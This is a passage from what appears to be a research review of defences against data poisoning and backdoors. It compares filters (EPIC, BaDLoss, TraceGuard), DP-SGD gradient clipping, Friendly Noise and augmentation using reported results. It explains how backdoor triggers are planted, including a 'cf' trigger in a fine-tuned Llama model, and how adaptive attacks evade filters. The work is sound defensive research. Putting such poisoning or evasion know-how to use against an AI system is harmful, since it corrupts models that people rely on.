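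Han and colleagues tested EPIC when training from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 gradient-matching poisons. EPIC discarded about 40% of the dataset but caught fewer than 60 of the poisons, whereas discarding 40% at random would have caught about 200. Yet attack success fell from 75–100% to 5–10%. This is consistent with the claim that only about 40 of 500 poisons matter, but we can't tell from the count whether EPIC removed those 40. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, EPIC again discarded 40% of the data, but Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 30% of trials, as often as with no defence. Yang and colleagues had run ten trials of the same attack on the same dataset and reported that EPIC reduced its success from 40% to zero.

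The four attacks in the original tests all hide small, computed changes in images. EPIC may work less well against crude attacks. If an attacker pastes the same patch on many photographs and gives them all the same wrong label, the photographs' gradients will probably be similar, and EPIC keeps examples whose gradients form a group. Yang and colleagues recognised that an attacker could try to make effective poisons cluster. They expected this to take a lot of computation and to weaken the attack, but did not test it.

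### Several backdoors in one dataset

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, found no earlier work that had tested backdoor defences against several attacks at once. They planted seven backdoors together in CIFAR-10 and six in GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The triggers included a four-pixel patch, a single pixel, blended noise, faint stripes and an optimised pattern. Each backdoor had a different target class, and no image carried two triggers. In total, they poisoned about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of the traffic signs.

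The models learned most of the backdoors at once. Average attack success was 81% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on the traffic signs, while clean accuracy stayed at 92% and 97%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoors.

The attacks also affected one another. On the traffic signs, the single-pixel backdoor succeeded only 1% of the time when it was the only attack, even though 4% of the images carried it. Alongside the other five attacks, it succeeded 93% of the time. Alex and colleagues suggest that the four-pixel patch, which sat in the same corner, made the network more sensitive to that corner. A developer who tests attacks one at a time could therefore dismiss an attack that would work in a real dataset. On CIFAR-10 the effect was reversed, and the single-pixel backdoor's success rate fell from 67% alone to 35% alongside other attacks.

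Alex and colleagues then tried six existing defences. Three were Neural Cleanse, activation clustering and spectral signatures. The fourth, frequency analysis, looks for unusual patterns in an image's frequencies. The fifth, Anti-Backdoor Learning, removes examples that the model learns suspiciously fast. The sixth, Cognitive Distillation, finds the smallest part of each image that produces the same response in the network as the whole image, and removes images for which that part is tiny. The last row of the table shows the researchers' own defence, BaDLoss.

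| Defence | CIFAR-10: average attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Traffic signs: average attack success | Traffic signs: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 92% | 89% | 97% |
| Neural Cleanse | 81% | 92% | 89% | 97% |
| Activation clustering | 83% | 92% | 89% | 98% |
| Spectral signatures | 46% | 91% | 81% | 97% |
| Frequency analysis | 29% | 10% | 74% | 97% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 64% | 91% | 86% | 97% |
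| Cognitive Distillation | 67% | 91% | 82% | 97% |
| BaDLoss | 8% | 88% | 10% | 95% |

The six existing defences left average attack success at 62% on CIFAR-10 and 83% on the traffic signs. The paper's abstract gives 64% and 84%, which match the averages only if the undefended model is included. Frequency analysis had the lowest attack success of the six on CIFAR-10, but it discarded so much data that the model did no better than chance. Spectral signatures nearly eliminated three of the seven backdoors on CIFAR-10 but left three others with success rates above 90%.

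Neural Cleanse worked much better against single backdoors than against several at once. On the traffic signs, five backdoors worked when planted alone, and Neural Cleanse reduced four of them to below 1%. When all the backdoors were present, it stopped none. It flags a class when the trigger needed to make the model predict that class is unusually small compared with the median across classes. Alex and colleagues point out that if enough classes are under attack, the median is low too and no class stands out. That explanation fits CIFAR-10, where seven of ten classes were under attack, better than the traffic signs, where six of 43 were.

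Alex and colleagues found that a model learns backdoored examples faster than clean ones with some triggers and more slowly with others. Some defences assume the first pattern and others the second, whereas BaDLoss looks for any unusual course of learning. The defender needs 250 training examples known to be clean. The defender trains the model for 30 passes through the data and records its loss on every example after each pass, which gives each example a list of losses, s_i. The example's score is the average distance ‖s_i − g‖ between its list and the 50 most similar lists g from the known clean examples. The defender discards the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

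With all the attacks present, one backdoor survived BaDLoss on each dataset. The striped trigger still worked 34% of the time on CIFAR-10, and a trigger hidden in the image's frequencies worked 49% of the time on the traffic signs. The comparison also favours BaDLoss because it discarded 40% of the data, while spectral signatures, Anti-Backdoor Learning and Cognitive Distillation discarded 15%. A 15% cut was large enough to remove all the poisons, but it left less room for error. It is unclear how much of BaDLoss's advantage comes from the larger cut.

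Against one attack at a time, BaDLoss did better on CIFAR-10, leaving an average attack success rate of 4%, but worse on the traffic signs, leaving 33% compared with 10% for Neural Cleanse. On the traffic signs, the blended noise trigger succeeded 67% of the time when used alone and 10% in the mixture. A defence that does well against several attacks at once may therefore do poorly against one of them alone.

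### Ranking image-text pairs

TraceGuard filters collections of images paired with text, such as captioned photographs, before anyone trains a model on them. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reason that a small group of poisons can change a model only if they reinforce one another. Their combined influence depends on how often a shared pattern occurs and whether the examples that carry it push the model the same way. Measuring this influence directly would require training the model and knowing which examples were poisons, so TraceGuard looks for indirect traces in the data using CLIP, a pretrained network that represents images and texts as lists of numbers.

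Suppose an attacker wants a model to describe dogs as parrots. They might add pictures that CLIP places among the dogs, with captions that mention parrots. Each pair could look plausible by itself, but its neighbours among the images would differ from its neighbours among the texts. Four of TraceGuard's six features measure such mismatches, and two concern repeated phrases:

- **Image-to-text support** compares an example's text with the texts of the examples whose images are most similar. A low value is suspicious.
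- **Text-to-image support** does the reverse, comparing the example's image with the images of the examples whose texts are most similar.
- **Neighbour disagreement** moves from an example to its image neighbours and then to their text neighbours, repeats this in the opposite order, and measures how far the two destinations differ.
- **The support gap** measures how much more closely an example resembles its neighbours in one medium than in the other.
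- **Phrase frequency** is the share of the whole collection that contains the example's most common phrase.
- **Erasure gain** measures how much image-to-text support rises when the filter deletes one phrase from the text, taking the phrase that makes the most difference.

Image-to-text support, for instance, is

S(i) = (1/k) · Σ_j ⟨e(t_i), e(t_j)⟩

where t_i is the text of example i, e(t_i) is CLIP's representation of it, and j runs over the k = 10 examples with the most similar images. The inner product is larger for more similar texts.

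A harmless but unusual example can have an extreme value on one feature, so TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings of the whole collection and counts how many of them place each example in their top 10%. It then picks the ranking whose top examples also rank highly in the others. To decide how much of that ranking to treat as suspicious, it tries cut-offs from 1% to 70% of the data and looks for one that separates examples with high counts from the rest.

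This first selection can be badly wrong, so TraceGuard also builds alternatives to it. If an uncommon phrase recurs among the suspects, it collects every example with that phrase, even those ranked lower. It also looks for a small group of top examples whose values on a feature are far more extreme than the next ones down. It removes the alternative whose examples have the highest counts compared with everything else, or the first selection if no alternative qualifies. Against the MP-Nav attack, this refinement raised the share of poisons found from 5% to 100% and cut the share of clean examples removed from 20% to 4%.

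Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard with the same settings on all 19 attack configurations, which covered models that learn to match images with text and models that generate text about images. On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples, and it found at least 90% of the poisons in every configuration. The best competing filter, VDC, uses a vision-language model to check whether image and text agree. It removed 46.9% of the poisons and 23.0% of the clean examples on average.

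The researchers then trained models on the filtered data and measured how well each attack still worked. This measure, which for most attacks was the attack success rate, was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations and at most 10% in 17. Against an attack called BadCLIP++, attack success was 4% with TraceGuard and 89% when the same number of examples were removed at random, so the effect did not come merely from training on less data.

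One of the two exceptions is an attack called ToxicTextCLIP. TraceGuard removed 91% of its poisons, yet the attack's success rate went from 93% to 94%. Removing every poison in a separate experiment reduced the rate to 1.6%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed had been enough for the attack to work. The other exception, TokenSwap, still succeeded 39% of the time in the main test but only 6% in a later controlled run, which suggests that single results vary considerably.

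Filtering also reduced performance on ordinary tasks by 19 points for the Shadowcast attack and by 14 for MP-Nav. Performance was just as low when the researchers removed only the poisons, so most of the loss did not come from discarding clean data. The model had apparently been learning something useful from the poisons as well.

### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard removes examples even from clean data. It removed between 5% and 10% of the examples from clean single-source collections, and 20% from a clean mixture of four sources, including 41% of one source and 6% of another. This happens partly because TraceGuard uses the smallest cut-off when none clearly separates the suspect examples, so it cannot conclude that the data are clean. A defender therefore cannot treat the removal of examples as evidence of an attack.

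The filter can also miss almost all of one attack's poisons when the data contains more than one attack. Li and colleagues put 600 poisons in a collection of 100,000 examples, half of them from BadCLIP++ and half from a simple patch backdoor. TraceGuard found all the poisons when each attack was used alone, but in the mixture it found 100% of the BadCLIP++ poisons and 4.67% of the patch poisons.

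The pattern reversed when two more attacks were added. TraceGuard found at least 90% of the patch poisons and of the poisons from both new attacks, but under 1% of those from BadCLIP++. When BadCLIP++ supplied fewer of the 600 poisons, the overall share found rose from 70% to 86%, largely because the attack TraceGuard missed made up less of the total. A high overall figure can therefore conceal a near-total failure against one attack. TraceGuard is exposed to mixtures like these because it selects only one suspicious set. It deliberately does not merge the alternatives, since the merged set could include unrelated clean examples.

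TraceGuard's performance changed just as sharply with the amount of poison. When Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for BadCLIP++, TraceGuard found every poison at 20% but none at the four rates they tried between zero and 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time. In the main test it had found every BadCLIP++ poison at a rate of only about 0.3%, as implied by the removal figures, so the rate alone cannot explain the misses. The make-up of the rest of the data probably matters too. Against another attack, the Concept-Guided Backdoor, TraceGuard did worse at a higher rate. It found all the poisons at 10% but only 3% of them at 20%, where the attack succeeded 90% of the time.

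The choice of pretrained network matters even more. Li and colleagues repeated the filtering of all 19 collections with four alternatives to the version of CLIP they had used. Averaged over the 19 attacks, the share of poisons found was 67%, 72%, 63% and 28%, compared with 98% in the main test. Filtering with one version of CLIP found 100% of the BadCLIP++ poisons but 0% of those from an attack called C², while filtering with another found 1% and 99.6%. A defender has no poison labels with which to check the choice of network. The main test's result therefore applies to one network, and the other results suggest that filtering with a new one would find fewer poisons.

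### Necessary properties or common ones

Filters based on training effects should be harder to evade than outlier filters, but only if attacks really need the properties they measure. Li and colleagues offer the most explicit argument that they do. Let J measure how strongly a model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, and ΔJ the increase caused by the poisons. They write

ΔJ = R + ε · Σ_z I(z)

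where ε is the poisoning rate, z is a pattern that several poisons share, such as a trigger or a phrase, and I(z) is the combined push from the poisons that carry it. R is everything else. The attack succeeds if ΔJ reaches some threshold κ. If R is smaller than κ, the shared patterns have to supply the difference, so at least one of them must push the model towards the attacker's goal.

The conclusion depends on the assumption about R, which includes interactions between poisons and any effect that cannot be traced to a shared pattern. The argument would not cover an attack that worked mainly through such effects. Even when the assumption holds, the argument shows only that a shared push exists in the model's training. Li and colleagues describe the further claim, that this push will be visible in CLIP's representations of the data, as an empirical prediction.

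The prediction was tested by weakening five attacks while keeping the number of poisons the same. The stronger the attack, the further its poisons were from the clean data on TraceGuard's features. Ordinary measures, such as how well an image matches its text, mostly showed no such trend. This is good evidence that, for these five attacks, the features track something connected with the attack's strength. But the most revealing feature differed between attacks, and for BadCLIP the best single feature caught only 28% of the poisons at a 5% false alarm rate.

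Direct comparisons between TraceGuard's features and gradients had mixed results. For BadCLIP, the rank correlation between the features and an example's estimated influence on training reached 0.76. For the Text-Guided Backdoor, an attack on image search that combines a trigger word with faint changes to the image, no correlation exceeded 0.26. TraceGuard still found all the poisons from that attack, so it may have been detecting something other than their influence.

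Adaptive attacks are a more demanding test. Li and colleagues rewrote the poisons' texts in two, four or eight ways, altered the images so that their neighbours matched better, or did both. When only the texts were reworded, TraceGuard still found every BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav poison. Altering the images as well as using four wordings reduced the share of BadCLIP++ poisons found to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%. This is what one would expect if the property were necessary for the attack to work.

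The Text-Guided Backdoor gave the opposite result. With just two wordings, the share of poisons TraceGuard found fell from 100% to 13%, while the attack's average success without a defence rose from 26% to 34%. After filtering, it succeeded 16% of the time, up from 1.6%. These averages come from three training runs that varied widely, so the apparent gain in strength may be chance, but there is no sign that hiding from TraceGuard weakened the attack. This case shows that not every attack needs the property TraceGuard measures, even though that property was common among the 19 attacks tested.

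The other two methods face the same question. A targeted attack does need its poisons to imitate the target's gradient, but EPIC also relies on each effective poison being isolated from the others. That isolation has been observed in particular attacks, and an attacker might avoid it by choosing the starting photographs carefully. De Gaspari and colleagues instead propose that poisons must move towards the target's class. Their filter summarises how each layer of a pretrained network represents an image, and removes the image if the summary is closer to the average of another class than to that of its own label. Against three targeted attacks that had all succeeded without a defence, the filter reduced attack success to about 4% on average with almost no loss of accuracy, and most poisons that escaped it were harmless. In these summaries, gradient-matching poisons tended to cluster together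 near the target's class, so whether they count as isolated depends on how isolation is measured.

Alex and colleagues base BaDLoss on the argument that a trigger must be a feature that natural images lack, so the model should learn it at an unusual pace. But the pace depends on the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, the model learned images with blended noise more slowly than clean images when there were few of them, and faster when there were many. An attacker could look for a rate in between at which the pace seems normal, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. They also cite evidence that the difference in pace shrinks when a model learns without labels by comparing examples with one another. An unusual pace of learning therefore seems to be a common result of backdoor attacks in ordinary supervised training, but not a requirement for every attack.

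Some poisoned examples may not be identifiable from any property of the data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 defences acting on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

None of the experiments with EPIC, BaDLoss or TraceGuard included an indiscriminate attack, and the reasoning behind these defences does not extend easily to one. EPIC and TraceGuard both rest on the assumption that a few poisoned examples have to move the model towards a chosen answer despite the influence of much more clean data. If an attacker slightly alters almost every example, little clean data is left to counteract the poisons. The poisons would then make up most of the representatives in EPIC and most of the neighbours in TraceGuard, so a clean example would be more likely to stand out than a poisoned one.

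## Clipping gradients and adding noise during training

A filter has to tell poisons from clean examples, and it can fail completely if it misses a few dozen poisons. Another group of defences leaves the poisons in the data and changes the training procedure to limit how much any single example can affect the model. The defender doesn't need to know which examples are poisons or what the attacker wants. However, this limit may not be enough if the attacker controls many examples.

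### How DP-SGD works

The best-known defence of this kind is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Abadi and colleagues introduced it in 2016 to protect privacy, because a model that learns little from any one person's record reveals little about that person. Ordinary training updates the weights with the average gradient of a small batch of examples. DP-SGD adds two operations:

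1. Compute the gradient g_i of each example in the batch separately.
2. Clip the gradients: shorten any that is longer than a limit C to length C, without changing its direction.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise to the sum.
4. Divide by the number of examples in the batch, B, and update the weights.

In symbols, the update is

θ ← θ − (η/B) · [ Σ_i g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + N(0, σ²C²I) ]

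where θ is the model's weights and η the step size. The last term is a separate random draw for each weight, from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC. The defender chooses the clipping limit C and the noise multiplier σ.

Suppose a batch contains 99 clean examples with gradients of length 0.5 and one poison with a gradient of length 50. For simplicity, assume all the gradients point the same way, so their lengths add up. Without clipping, the poison contributes 50 of the total of 99.5, or about half. If the defender clips gradients to a maximum length of 1, the clean gradients stay the same and the poison's gradient shrinks to 1, which is about 2% of the new total of 50.5.

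Clipping does not affect poisons whose gradients are of ordinary length. Suppose that 20 of the 100 examples are poisons and that every gradient has length 0.5, which is under the limit. The poisons then supply 20% of the total gradient length with or without clipping. Their real influence is probably greater, because clean examples pull the weights in many directions and partly cancel out. If the 80 clean gradients pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would have a length of about 0.5 × √80, or 4.5, while 20 poison gradients pointing the same way would have a sum of length 10.

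Noise can disrupt poisons that clipping misses, but it also disrupts ordinary learning. In a network with a million weights, noise with σ = 0.4 has a total length of about 400C, where C is the clipping threshold, while 100 clipped gradients add up to at most 100C. The model can still learn because the noise averages out over many steps, while gradients that consistently point in the same direction accumulate. For the same reason, many poisons that consistently push the model in one direction can still influence it.

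### Tests against indiscriminate and targeted attacks

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) looked for a defence based on the fact that all poisoning attacks have to work through the gradients. They compared the gradients of poisoned and clean examples on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. In one experiment they overlaid coats on images labelled "dress". In another they put a white square on 1% of the images and labelled those images "coat".

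The poisons' gradients were longer than the clean ones and pointed in different directions, and stronger poisons generally showed larger differences. But with the white squares, the differences faded as the model learned the trigger. Clipping can therefore do the most against a backdoor early in training, before the model has learned it.

Hong and colleagues proposed that a general defence should limit the length of gradients and reduce differences in their direction, an approach they called gradient shaping. They tried DP-SGD as a ready-made way to do this, often with too little noise to provide meaningful privacy. They tested DP-SGD against two indiscriminate attacks and one targeted attack, but not against a backdoor attack.

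The indiscriminate attacks were random label flipping and an optimised attack by Steinhardt and colleagues. The model was a linear classifier that distinguished dresses from coats, and the attacker added poisons equal to up to 40% of the clean data. At that rate, label flipping lowered an undefended model's accuracy by 2.8%. Clipping gradients to length 4 reduced the drop to 1.1%, and adding noise brought no further benefit. The optimised attack lowered the undefended model's accuracy by 17.8%. Clipping to lengths between 4 and 8 did not help, and clipping to length 2 increased the drop to 21.7%.

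The targeted attack was feature collision, by an attacker who knew the model's weights. The victim had already trained the model on clean data and then continued training with the poison included. When the attacker used a single poison, DP-SGD worked well on two of the three datasets:

- On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, clipping and a little noise reduced attack success from 47% to 9%. The model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy.
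- On Fashion-MNIST, clipping to length 1 reduced attack success to 1.3% and cost 4% of the accuracy. Clipping to length 2 and adding more noise stopped every attack, again for less than a tenth of the accuracy.
- On CIFAR-10, the best settings reduced attack success from 50% to 21% and cost 15% of the accuracy.

An attacker who could add several poisons overcame the clipping. On Purchase-100, attack success stayed above 94% at every clipping limit, and lowering the limit from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Adding enough noise stopped or nearly stopped the attack, but it also made the model much less accurate. With a linear classifier, attack success fell to 7% while the model lost 75% of its accuracy, and with a small neural network, attack success fell to zero while the model lost 61%. Hong and colleagues pointed out that DP-SGD adds the same amount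 of noise throughout training, although gradients shrink as the model learns. They suggested scaling the noise to the gradients but did not test this.

DP-SGD also gave some protection when the defender used it only at the start. Hong and colleagues trained a model with DP-SGD on clean data and then continued with ordinary training on poisoned data. A single poison succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 47% when both stages used ordinary training. With several poisons the attack always succeeded, but it needed an average of 3.5 poisons instead of 1.8. A company that publishes a pretrained model could therefore make poisoning slightly harder for people who fine-tune it by training it with DP-SGD.

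### Is the strong indiscriminate attack realistic?

Hong and colleagues called the optimised attack that defeated DP-SGD unrealistic because of its poisons. At the highest poisoning rate, 3,970 of the 4,320 poisons were copies of a single coat, and the other 350 were dresses of two kinds. The model fitted these large groups first and adjusted to the clean data afterwards. Clipping cannot handle this case because identical examples have identical gradients.

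A person looking through the data would probably notice thousands of copies of one odd coat, though a little random noise would disguise them. Other attacks can also rely on repetition, since Koh and colleagues proved that copies of just two poisons are often enough. The amount of poison required is a bigger obstacle, because few attackers could supply 40% as much data as the victim already has.

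Until recently, another reason to set such attacks aside was that they worked mainly on simple models. Hong and colleagues cite an attempt on neural networks that lowered accuracy by less than 1%. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) showed that poisoning as little as 1% of the data can reduce a neural network to random guessing.

They started from attacks on distributed learning, where many computers each calculate a gradient and send it to a central server. A malicious computer can send any gradient it likes, which makes it easy to wreck the model. A data poisoner can only supply examples, and the victim computes the gradients. Bouaziz and colleagues bridged this gap with gradient inversion, a technique that others had developed to reconstruct private training data from gradients. At every training step, the attacker does the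 following:

1. Use the model's current weights and some similar data to estimate what the clean gradients will be.
2. Calculate a gradient that would harm the model.
3. Adjust the pixels of a few images until their gradients are as close as possible to the harmful one.
4. Add these images to the next training batch.

The most effective version used a harmful gradient from an earlier attack named Little is Enough, which for each weight is

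g_attack = g_average − z · s

where g_average is the average clean gradient, s is the standard deviation of the clean gradients, and z is a number that the attacker chooses. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a small network and plain stochastic gradient descent, three of four training runs collapsed when 1% of each batch was poisoned.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the victim trained the model. The same network did not collapse when trained with Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each update. Its accuracy was 67.1% without poisons, 66.3% with 1% poisons and 62.1% with 20% poisons. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, did collapse under Adam, but only at higher poisoning rates. Saving the best version of the model during training also limited the damage. The attack weakened further when the poisons had to stay close to real photographs.

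These results do not make Hong and colleagues' exception realistic. The new attack needs far fewer poisons and works on neural networks, but the attacker has to know the model's weights at every step and supply fresh poisons each time. Bouaziz and colleagues describe these conditions as impractical for now. An ordinary poisoner has to prepare all the poisons before training begins. Participants in some distributed systems do receive the current weights, but they can often send a harmful gradient directly instead of disguising it as data. The experiment does show that the limited range of gradients an image can produce is not enough to protect a neural network.

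Bouaziz and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, a defence that averages only the gradients that lie closest to one another, but did not test the clipping of individual gradients. Multi-Krum made the model more robust overall, but the Little is Enough attack could still evade it with 5% poisons, because the attack's gradients stay within the normal spread of the clean ones.

Clipping would probably stop the crudest form of the attack, which tries to reverse the direction of training. A single poison among 100 examples can do this only if its gradient is more than 99 times as long as the average clean gradient, and clipping would prevent that unless the clean gradients nearly cancelled out. Clipping's effect on Little is Enough is less clear, because that attack's gradients can be of ordinary length if z is small.

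### What the privacy guarantee adds

DP-SGD comes with a mathematical guarantee that might seem to settle how much protection it gives. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set O of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

where a smaller ε or δ means stronger privacy. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) applied this guarantee to poisoning. Suppose that a model trained on clean data with ε = 1 has a 1% chance of calling a particular dog a parrot. Leaving δ aside, one poison can raise that chance to at most 2.7%.

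For k poisons the factor is e^(kε), so the guarantee weakens quickly. Two poisons could raise the chance to 7.4%, and with five the calculated limit is above 100%, so it no longer bounds the chance at all. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, note that the certificate on CIFAR-10 is valid only if the attacker changes a single training example. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a tighter analysis of DP-SGD and compares it with certificates from voting ensembles.

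Privacy without clipping can even make poisoning worse. Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and added five mislabelled copies of one test image. They measured a defence by its vulnerability,

V = (L_defended − L_clean) / (L_poisoned − L_clean)

Each L is the loss on the target image. L_defended comes from the defended model trained on poisoned data, and the other two come from undefended models, one trained on clean data and one on poisoned data. A perfect defence scores 0 and a useless one scores 1.

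A method that achieves privacy by adding a random term to the training loss became more vulnerable as privacy increased, with a median score of 9 at ε = 2, 17 at ε = 1 and 27 at ε = 0.5. The images that were easiest to poison were also the ones that private models most often misclassified, even without poison.

Clipping without noise did better, but it beat ordinary training in only 45%, 60% and 50% of cases with clipping limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that earlier successes with DP-SGD probably came from the clipping rather than from privacy itself.

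A more recent test used a language model. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion weights, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor by inserting the letters "cf" at a random place in some of the 67,349 training examples and changing the labels. They ran every configuration five times:

| Poisons | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DP-SGD with ε = 8 | Attack success, DP-SGD with ε = 1 |
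|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

DP-SGD almost eliminated the backdoor when 0.1% of the data was poisoned but had no effect when 5% was, so a test at only one of these rates would have been misleading. Waheed and colleagues explain that the 67 poisoned examples at the lower rate act as a few outliers, whereas the 3,367 at the higher rate form a group whose gradients share a direction. From a baseline of 95.8%, clean accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1.

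The formal guarantee is too weak to explain the good results. For 67 poisons at ε = 1, it allows the probability of an outcome to rise by a factor of up to e^67, or about 10^29. The defence still worked against far more poisons than the guarantee usefully covers. The stronger privacy setting also added little protection relative to the accuracy lost, which fits the view that clipping provides most of the protection.

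The defender must also do the clipping themselves. In federated learning, participants train on their own data and send only updates to a central server. In experiments with handwritten digits, *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) found that, without other defences, a backdoor succeeded nearly 100% of the time if the malicious participants skipped the privacy steps. Attackers who followed the steps had much less success, but the noise may also hide the statistical signs that other defences use to spot poisoned updates.

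### Friendly Noise

DP-SGD adds noise to gradients, but a defender can add it to the training images instead. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) designed such a defence against poisons made with faint, computed changes to images, in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*. They found that effective gradient-matching poisons sit at sharp peaks in the training loss, so even a small further change to the image alters the gradient and spoils the match.

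Large random changes would also harm ordinary learning. Friendly Noise therefore looks for the largest change to each image that barely affects the model's answer. After five passes through the data, the defender chooses noise n_i for each image x_i to minimise

KL( f(x_i + n_i) ‖ f(x_i) ) − λ‖n_i‖

where f gives the model's probabilities for each class. The KL divergence measures how much the noise changes those probabilities, and the second term rewards larger noise, with λ setting the balance between them. No colour value may change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The noise ends up mostly in parts of the image where the model's answer is stable.

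This friendly noise stays the same for the rest of training. At every step, the defender also adds random noise of similar size, which is different each time. The defence adds little computation, because the defender computes the friendly noise only once and can use a smaller network to do so.

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned:

| Attack | Attack success, without and with Friendly Noise | Clean accuracy, without and with Friendly Noise |
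|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 75% → 0% | 93.5% → 91.5% |
| MetaPoison | 45% → 20% | 87.6% → 90.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 83% → 22% | 91.6% → 89.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% → 35% | 92.1% → 79.4% |
| Feature collision | 100% → 30% | 92.1% → 79.1% |

Accuracy rose under MetaPoison because the defended model trained with the usual random cropping and flipping and the undefended one did not, rather than because of the noise. In a separate test against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 92% to 31%. The defence was clearly weaker in the last two rows, where the victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network.

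The results for gradient matching leave some doubt about whether the friendly noise is needed. On its own, it left attack success at 10%. Random noise drawn evenly from a fixed range, without friendly noise, gave 0% attack success and 91.6% accuracy, about the same as the full method. Two other kinds of random noise reduced accuracy to about 89%, so the friendly noise may help with those. Each method had only 20 trials, so one trial changes the attack success rate by five percentage points.

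### Adaptive attacks on Friendly Noise

Liu and colleagues claim that adaptive attacks cannot break the defence because the attacker would have to prepare for every possible pattern of random noise. There are 2^p patterns if each of p pixel values can go up or down by a fixed amount, and p is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

The attacker needs less than this argument implies. The poisons only have to work on average, and the attacker can estimate that average from a sample of patterns. Gradient matching and Sleeper Agent already handle random cropping and flipping this way, by including altered copies of the images when computing the poisons.

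Liu and colleagues tried this approach with Sleeper Agent. Attack success against the defence rose from 21.5% to 31.1% when the attacker prepared for random noise, and to 30.5% when the attacker also included friendly noise from earlier runs. They treat the rise as insignificant because each figure has a margin of 8 to 9 points. The test is too weak to support the claim, because it can't distinguish between no effect and an increase of about half in attack success, and it covers only one simple adaptation. In 2024, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin still listed adaptive attacks on Friendly Noise as future work.

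### Comparing the defences on the same attacks

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin re-tested DP-SGD and Friendly Noise on three attacks, with 100 runs of each and 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They compared them with their own defence, which adds random noise to every image before training and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noise into pictures. The aim is to wash out the attacker's faint changes along with the noise. Each cell gives attack success followed by clean accuracy:

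| Attack | No defence | DP-SGD | Friendly Noise | Diffusion denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 100%, 93.5% | 7%, 93.9% | 10%, 90.2% | 0%, 93.5% |
| Gradient matching | 65%, 92.3% | 4%, 76.0% | 8%, 87.6% | 9%, 86.5% |
| Sleeper Agent | 35%, 92.4% | 5%, 74.8% | 14%, 87.4% | 17%, 86.0% |

DP-SGD stopped most of the attacks. It lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 points when the victim trained from scratch, but not when the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network, as in the Bullseye Polytope test. Liu and colleagues had found a similar drop, with accuracy of 76% under gradient matching and 70% under Sleeper Agent.

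Some of the remaining attack success under DP-SGD may be ordinary error. A model with 76% accuracy gets 24% of images wrong. If it spread those errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would choose the class the attacker wants 2.7% of the time without any poison.

Compared with the original tests, Friendly Noise did better against Bullseye Polytope but worse against gradient matching, where it also reduced accuracy more. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) lists 0% attack success for gradient matching and 8% for both Bullseye Polytope and a backdoor called Narcissus. For Narcissus, the spread around that average was 22 points, so the defence must have done much worse in some cases. In the same comparison, compressing the images as JPEG files kept attack success below 2%. These faint poisons appear fragile enough that many kinds of disturbance stop them.

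This evidence covers only poisons that are fragile in that way. Noise of 16 levels out of 255 will not hide a bright patch, and no amount of noise corrects a flipped label. Liu and colleagues designed their method for faint clean-label poisons and argue that manual or automatic checks can easily catch cruder ones. Abad and colleagues cast doubt on this by finding that a clustering defence can fail even against BadNets. A defender who relied on image noise would still need another method for the simplest attacks.

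### Data augmentation

Most image training already uses data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images at every pass, usually by cropping and flipping them. Strong augmentation makes larger changes, such as blending two photographs and their labels or pasting part of one photograph over another. A poison then rarely reaches the model in the exact form the attacker computed. Borgnia and colleagues argued in 2021 that strong augmentation could protect against both poisoning and backdoors without reducing accuracy.

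The claim that strong augmentation preserves accuracy has held up better than the claim that it protects against poisoning. When Liu and colleagues compared defences against Sleeper Agent, strong augmentation barely changed accuracy but reduced attack success only from 83% to 70%.

Augmentation may work better in combination with other changes to training. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) combined it with a penalty on the input gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when the image changes slightly. The penalty is the squared length of that gradient,

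‖∇_x L‖²

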